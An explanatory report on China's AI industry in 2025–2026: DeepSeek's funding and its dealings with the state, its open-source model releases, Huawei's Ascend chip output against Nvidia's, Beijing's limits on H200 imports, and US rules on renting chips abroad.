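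The summary in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) puts DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the United States, with a twentieth of the computing power. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) puts the Chinese industry 6 to 18 months behind. Liang was raising money, which is a reason to stress the need for chips, but he had made the same complaint in 2024, when he had no plans to raise money.

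The controls probably also made DeepSeek more efficient, though they were one reason among several. Liang said in 2024 that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones for the same result. He said weaker model design and training methods doubled the requirement, and getting less out of their data doubled it again. He was trying to close those gaps, and a shortage of chips must have made this more urgent. But he also wanted low prices for their own sake. In May 2024, V2 cost users one yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo, and started a price war among Chinese companies.

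### The state takes an interest

The government noticed DeepSeek before investors did. On 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out and a week before the fall in share prices, Liang attended a meeting at which Premier Li Qiang asked for opinions on the government's annual work report. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile republished by Fidelity, describes him as looking young beside the grey-haired academics, officials and state company heads.

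On 17 February, state television showed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in the audience when Xi met leading private entrepreneurs. CGTN (2025) called DeepSeek the "latest rising AI star", but six other executives gave the speeches, including Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei (Fortune, 2025). The meeting was about private business in general, where confidence had been low since the 2021 crackdown on technology companies. *Xi chairs symposium on private enterprise* interprets the meeting as an attempt to build on the better mood DeepSeek had helped create.

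The attention also brought restrictions. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of February that the authorities had told AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. In March the technology site The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports, and that officials in Zhejiang were screening potential investors. Investor screening is close to the seventh action on Hogarth's list, stopping foreign investors from taking stakes, but the list doesn't include keeping a company's own staff in the country.

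In April the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi called for self-reliance and a "new whole-nation system", which means concentrating the country's resources on a few technologies, and said China must master high-end chips and basic software. Xinhua reported that he also told officials to face up to the gaps, a more sober message than the one on social media.

The "AI+" opinions of August 2025 set targets for adoption and focus mainly on using AI throughout the economy. DeepSeek had made this easier, since any hospital or city office could now run a capable Chinese model on its own machines. The opinions also support work on AI chips and encourage universities to give students academic credit for open-source contributions. Despite DeepSeek's success, the leadership still considered the chip problem unsolved. In October the Communist Party's Central Committee recommended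 that the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan fully implement "AI+" and use "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in a list of technologies, starting with integrated circuits.

The state became a shareholder in DeepSeek only in June 2026, in the company's first round of outside investment. Liang was the largest backer, with about 20 of the 50 billion yuan (Jiang (2026), *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*), though press speculation had the Big Fund leading the round. A national fund for the AI industry put in 1 billion, or 2%, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资，AI赛道再添重磅催化* (2026). Liang paused a second round in July, annoyed that his remarks about China's dependence on Nvidia had become public (Stanciuc (2026), *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*). The round went ahead in October and raised nearly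 $16 billion, some of it from China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The state's investments fit the fourth action on Hogarth's list, direct investment in a key company, but they came more than a year after the January 2025 releases they rewarded.

### Giving the models away

DeepSeek's licence for R1 lets anyone, including American competitors, copy the model and sell services based on it. A government trying to get ahead of its rivals would not obviously want its best-known AI company to give its work to them.

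Liang made the decision. In 2024 he called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that it earned the company respect. In Reuters' translation of the same interview, a company that open-sources its work "will have soft power", which sounds more political, although the power would still belong to the company. By 2026 he also had a commercial argument. DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months, and other companies that run its models can't profitably undercut those prices. The investor Kevin Xu, whom Afra quotes, sees mixed motives among Chinese open-source engineers in general, "some nationalism, some engineering pride". These engineers want foreigners to find their work good enough to use.

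The government has since made openness part of its diplomacy. At the April 2025 session Xi said that AI could be an international public good, almost exactly the alternative to AI nationalism that Hogarth had hoped for. On 26 July, at a conference in Shanghai, Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with developing countries, and mentioned the shortage of chips as one obstacle to progress.

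This is partly self-interested. Three days earlier the White House had published a plan to export American AI to its allies, and the Chinese government wanted the new organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Free models also win users abroad who might otherwise pay American companies. But the Chinese government has less control over those users than Washington has over Chinese chip buyers, because DeepSeek cannot take back a model someone has already downloaded.

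## Huawei's Ascend chips and Beijing's limits on Nvidia imports, 2025 to 2026

Liang Wenfeng told investors that DeepSeek could not afford Nvidia's chips. The main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend series. By late 2026 DeepSeek was using Ascend chips to run its models for the public, but Huawei could not make nearly enough. During 2025 and 2026 the US government agreed to allow the sale of some better chips to China, but the Chinese government kept most of them out.

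### The parts of an Ascend chip

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. A base layer of fine wiring connects the logic dies, which do the calculating, to the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each and 128 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea.

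TSMC had needed a US licence to make Huawei's chips since 2020, but Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers through another company in 2024. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in all. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The US government announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December, and Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in between. Earlier purchases and other suppliers brought the stockpile to 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each.

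The 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, depends much more on Chinese factories. SMIC makes its two logic dies, each only about 400 square millimetres. Huawei probably shrank them to improve the yield, the share of dies that work. Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect rate, about 18% of dies the size of the 910C's would work, compared with 35% of dies the size of the 950's. Each wafer would also hold more of the smaller dies. However, the smaller dies limit the chip's speed. The 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly half as many as Nvidia's H100, released in 2022.

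Huawei sells the 950 in two versions because it is short of HBM. The 950PR probably uses a cheaper and slower kind of memory from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second, half as much as the 910C. The 950DT has HBM and moves 4 terabytes a second. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of inference, in which the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once and does a lot of calculation for each byte it reads. It saves its HBM for the second stage, in which the chip writes the answer one token at a time and slow memory holds it back, because it has to read the model's parameters again for each token.

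The state has funded this part of the supply chain. According to Patel and colleagues, the third round of the Big Fund invested $2 billion in CXMT.

### Linking weaker chips

Huawei makes up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips in one rack. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Huawei planned to ship at the end of 2026, links 8,192 chips. Nvidia's B300 is rated 6.75 times as fast as the SuperPoD's Ascend 950 chips, so a SuperPoD has the rated computing power of about 1,200 B300s, or 17 Nvidia racks.

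Whether users get that computing power depends on the network. In Nvidia's rack, any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed, even when all 72 do so at once. Huawei managed the same with 384 chips but can't with 8,192, so it arranges them in levels, with 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod and eight pods to a system. Each chip can send a terabyte a second into the network, but data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. Software therefore has to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbours. Mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek's suit this design because engineers can spread the experts over many chips and, by Huawei's account, 96% of the messages between them are only two bytes long. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best in large systems, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge the SuperPoD. A system this large also uses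 more electricity and has more parts that can fail.

Software is a weakness at every scale. Huawei's CANN, its equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, is much less mature. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes one consequence for vLLM, a popular program for serving models. The Ascend version is a separate codebase that rewrites or overrides large parts of the original, and it supports only some of the features that work on Nvidia chips. By Epoch AI's measure, a 910C has almost 80% of an H100's processing power, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed only 60% as well, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations.

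Linking chips together also does not increase the supply. All the Ascend chips made in 2026 would fill about 180 SuperPoDs.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips. It compares them in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's speed by that of Nvidia's H100. A 950 counts as about 0.51 of an H100, while Epoch AI's total implies about 0.79 for the 910C, so the older 910C is faster by this measure.

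| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower substitute, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips provide as much computing power as 23 million H100s, about 26 times Huawei's total. Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips, and its average chip is 6.6 times as powerful (3.9 H100-equivalents against 0.59).

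The estimate is uncertain, especially the smuggling figure, which Epoch AI infers from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls highly speculative. But the conclusion holds across Epoch AI's range, in which Huawei's output is at most 6% of Nvidia's. McGuire's most generous case, which assumed 2 million Ascends for 2026, put it at about 4%.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many Ascend chips Huawei can make. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues calculated that Chinese factories and the remaining TSMC stock could supply enough logic dies for over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, but that CXMT's HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. Chinese negotiators seem to have reached the same conclusion, since in trade talks they asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines. Patel and colleagues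 expected Ascend production to fall in 2026 unless more foreign HBM arrived, but Epoch AI expects it to nearly double, largely because Huawei found a use for slower memory that Patel and colleagues had thought unsuitable for serving models at scale.

About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips still use foreign HBM, and these provide over 40% of the computing power. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, Nvidia's chips would have nearly 200 times as much total computing power as Huawei's. Epoch AI attributes this to Nvidia having 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. By 2028, it expects the HBM gap to narrow to 11 times as CXMT expands, and the gap in computing power per gigabyte to widen to 9 times. Nvidia's overall lead would still be about 100 times, but Huawei's slower chips would by then account for nearly half of it.

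Huawei has few ways to make its chips faster. Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC is unlikely to get beyond the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before 2030. Huawei plans to put more silicon in each package, and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to a chip that Nvidia released in late 2024. After that, Huawei wants to stack layers of logic, a method it calls LogicFolding, which is due to reach the Ascend series in 2030. Nvidia plans to stack denser dies two years earlier.

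China doesn't have to match Nvidia's output to be self-reliant, since Nvidia supplies the whole world. But Huawei's output also falls short of demand within China. Chi and Xu, in the state-run Global Times, put shipments of AI chips for data centres at about 2 million in the first half of 2026, more than Huawei is expected to make in the whole year.

### Models on Chinese chips

Ascend chips are harder to use for training than for inference, because training requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks. DeepSeek tried to train R2, its planned successor to R1, on them. Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Patel and colleagues also reported that Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model.

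In June 2026 Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen said they had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions. It comes after pre-training, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text and which takes the most computing power. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, took the news from a social media post by the Shenzhen government that did not list DeepSeek among the partners. Less than two weeks later Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, wrote that Chinese chips were widely used for inference, but that none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on them.

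Chinese companies then completed full training runs on domestic chips. Chi and Xu report that the delivery company Meituan finished training its LongCat-2.0 model in June on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. In early December the state-owned operator China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, which it had trained from start to finish on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. The company had livestreamed the training system for three days in November. Engineers from China Telecom and Huawei adapted the model's design to the chips, which raised training speed by 15 to 30%.

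China Telecom's run shows that Huawei has overcome at least some of the problems that stopped R2. On paper, the cluster had the power of about 6,500 H100s, three times as much as the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3. The model is modest, using about 17 billion parameters at a time, fewer than half as many as V3 did two years earlier. If these 910Cs were like the one in the teardown, they contained Taiwanese dies and Korean memory, so the hardware was not entirely Chinese.

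The evidence is stronger for inference. In September 2025 most of DeepSeek's output still came from Western chips, according to Patel and colleagues. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascends. DeepSeek said this code already handled large amounts of real traffic. 凤凰网科技 reported figures for the 950DT. With prompts averaging 98,000 tokens, users typically waited 0.277 seconds for an answer to begin and then received about 138 tokens a second. Part of the speed came from reusing the 97% of the input that DeepSeek had already processed and stored.

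DeepSeek calculated that each Ascend card brings in about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs around $20,000, so a card earning this much around the clock would pay for itself in about seven weeks, not counting electricity, servers and other costs. At that rate, supply rather than price limits the use of more Ascends. But DeepSeek has not tied itself to Huawei. Its serving software, DeepInfer, also runs on Nvidia chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026).

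Other developers describe the same shortage. In December 2026 Yan Junjie, founder of the Shanghai company MiniMax, gave its new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it. His engineers had redesigned the model so that only about 0.2% of the data enters the calculations, and he said this and other changes had made the model 55 times as efficient as it was two months earlier.

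### The Nvidia chips that Beijing kept out

Despite this shortage of computing power, the Chinese government refused to let in the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. The US government had banned the chip in 2025 and then let sales resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that resuming sales was necessary to restart Chinese shipments of rare earth minerals and magnets.

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20 and about the same as the H100, with faster memory than the H100. By May 2026 the US government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July, according to The Information, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of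 H200s for training. The total might be under 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference.

Few H200s had arrived by the autumn. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report from November, said about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had each received around 10,000. Together, the chips in Hong Kong had about two-thirds as much processing power as all the Ascends Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

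Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, weaker Nvidia cards that US rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

McGuire, writing in December 2025, thought China had almost certainly refused the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. The only alternative he considered was that Chinese leaders did not understand how few chips their own industry could make. The tactic may have worked, since the H200 was a much better offer, but the government then restricted the H200 too. It could still be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Trump had declined to sell, but its instructions in July fit a simpler explanation, that it is protecting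 a market for Chinese chips. Officials allowed foreign chips for training, where Ascends are weakest, and tried to keep inference for Chinese suppliers. This gives Huawei customers whose engineers will find and fix faults in its software.

The government was making China's leading AI companies wait for chips they wanted so that it could build up a domestic supplier. This is ordinary industrial protection, and it comes closer to Hogarth's AI nationalism than anything in the 2017 plan, which had invited foreign AI companies in. The motive may still have been defensive, since the US government had banned the H20 and then allowed it within a year, giving China good reason not to depend on further US offers.

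### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia's best chips by renting them in data centres outside China. US rules controlled where the chips went but not who used them over the internet. In November 2026 the US government moved to close this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting around the controls through "remote computing arrangements" in third countries.

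According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers have needed a licence since 19 November for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s, each of which scores about 15,800 (989 × 16). Linked data centres count as one, so operators cannot stay below it by splitting a large customer between sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

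The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. The US government sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted from these countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) connects the rule with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Malaysia and elsewhere to Chinese customers. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China.

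If the Commerce Department enforces the rule strictly, Beijing's import limits will hurt companies in China more, because those that could not import H200s have until now been able to rent equivalent or better chips in Malaysia. The 90 days run until February 2027, so it is too early to know how many companies will lose access.

### Should the United States sell?

McGuire argues that the controls are working and should stay. He says Huawei is falling further behind and that large sales of H200s would give up the advantage. The production figures support his claim that Huawei is falling behind. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, made with more recent data, is close to his, and the 950's rated speed is lower than the 910C's. But the controls had large gaps. Without the TSMC dies and the Korean memory, Huawei would have made many fewer chips in 2024 and 2025.

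The numbers behind his warning about the H200 also look sound. He calculated that if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, this would exceed China's own annual production until at least 2028 or 2029. On Epoch AI's figures, it would be more than three times Huawei's output for 2026. But sales on this scale did not happen, and after December 2025 it was the Chinese government that prevented them.

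Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, argues that selling chips to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology, while bans hand the market to Huawei. The orders for RTX cards and the price of smuggled servers suggest he is right that Chinese companies prefer Nvidia when they have the choice. His fear about bans also has some support, since DeepSeek, MiniMax and China Telecom have adapted their models or software to Ascend chips, and DeepSeek has given its code away. Epoch AI thinks this could start a cycle in which heavy use improves Huawei's CANN software and attracts more users, though it considers the cycle young and CANN still years behind Nvidia's CUDA.

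The weak point in Huang's argument is that sales can't keep China dependent if its government leaves the chips in Hong Kong. Officials restricted the H200 precisely because they did not want to rely on American technology. But Huawei can't take over the whole market soon. Epoch AI calculates that even if Chinese memory production grows 18-fold by the end of 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. That would still be 14 to 20 times as much as Huawei makes now, and Beijing's limits on imports help ensure that it will have buyers.
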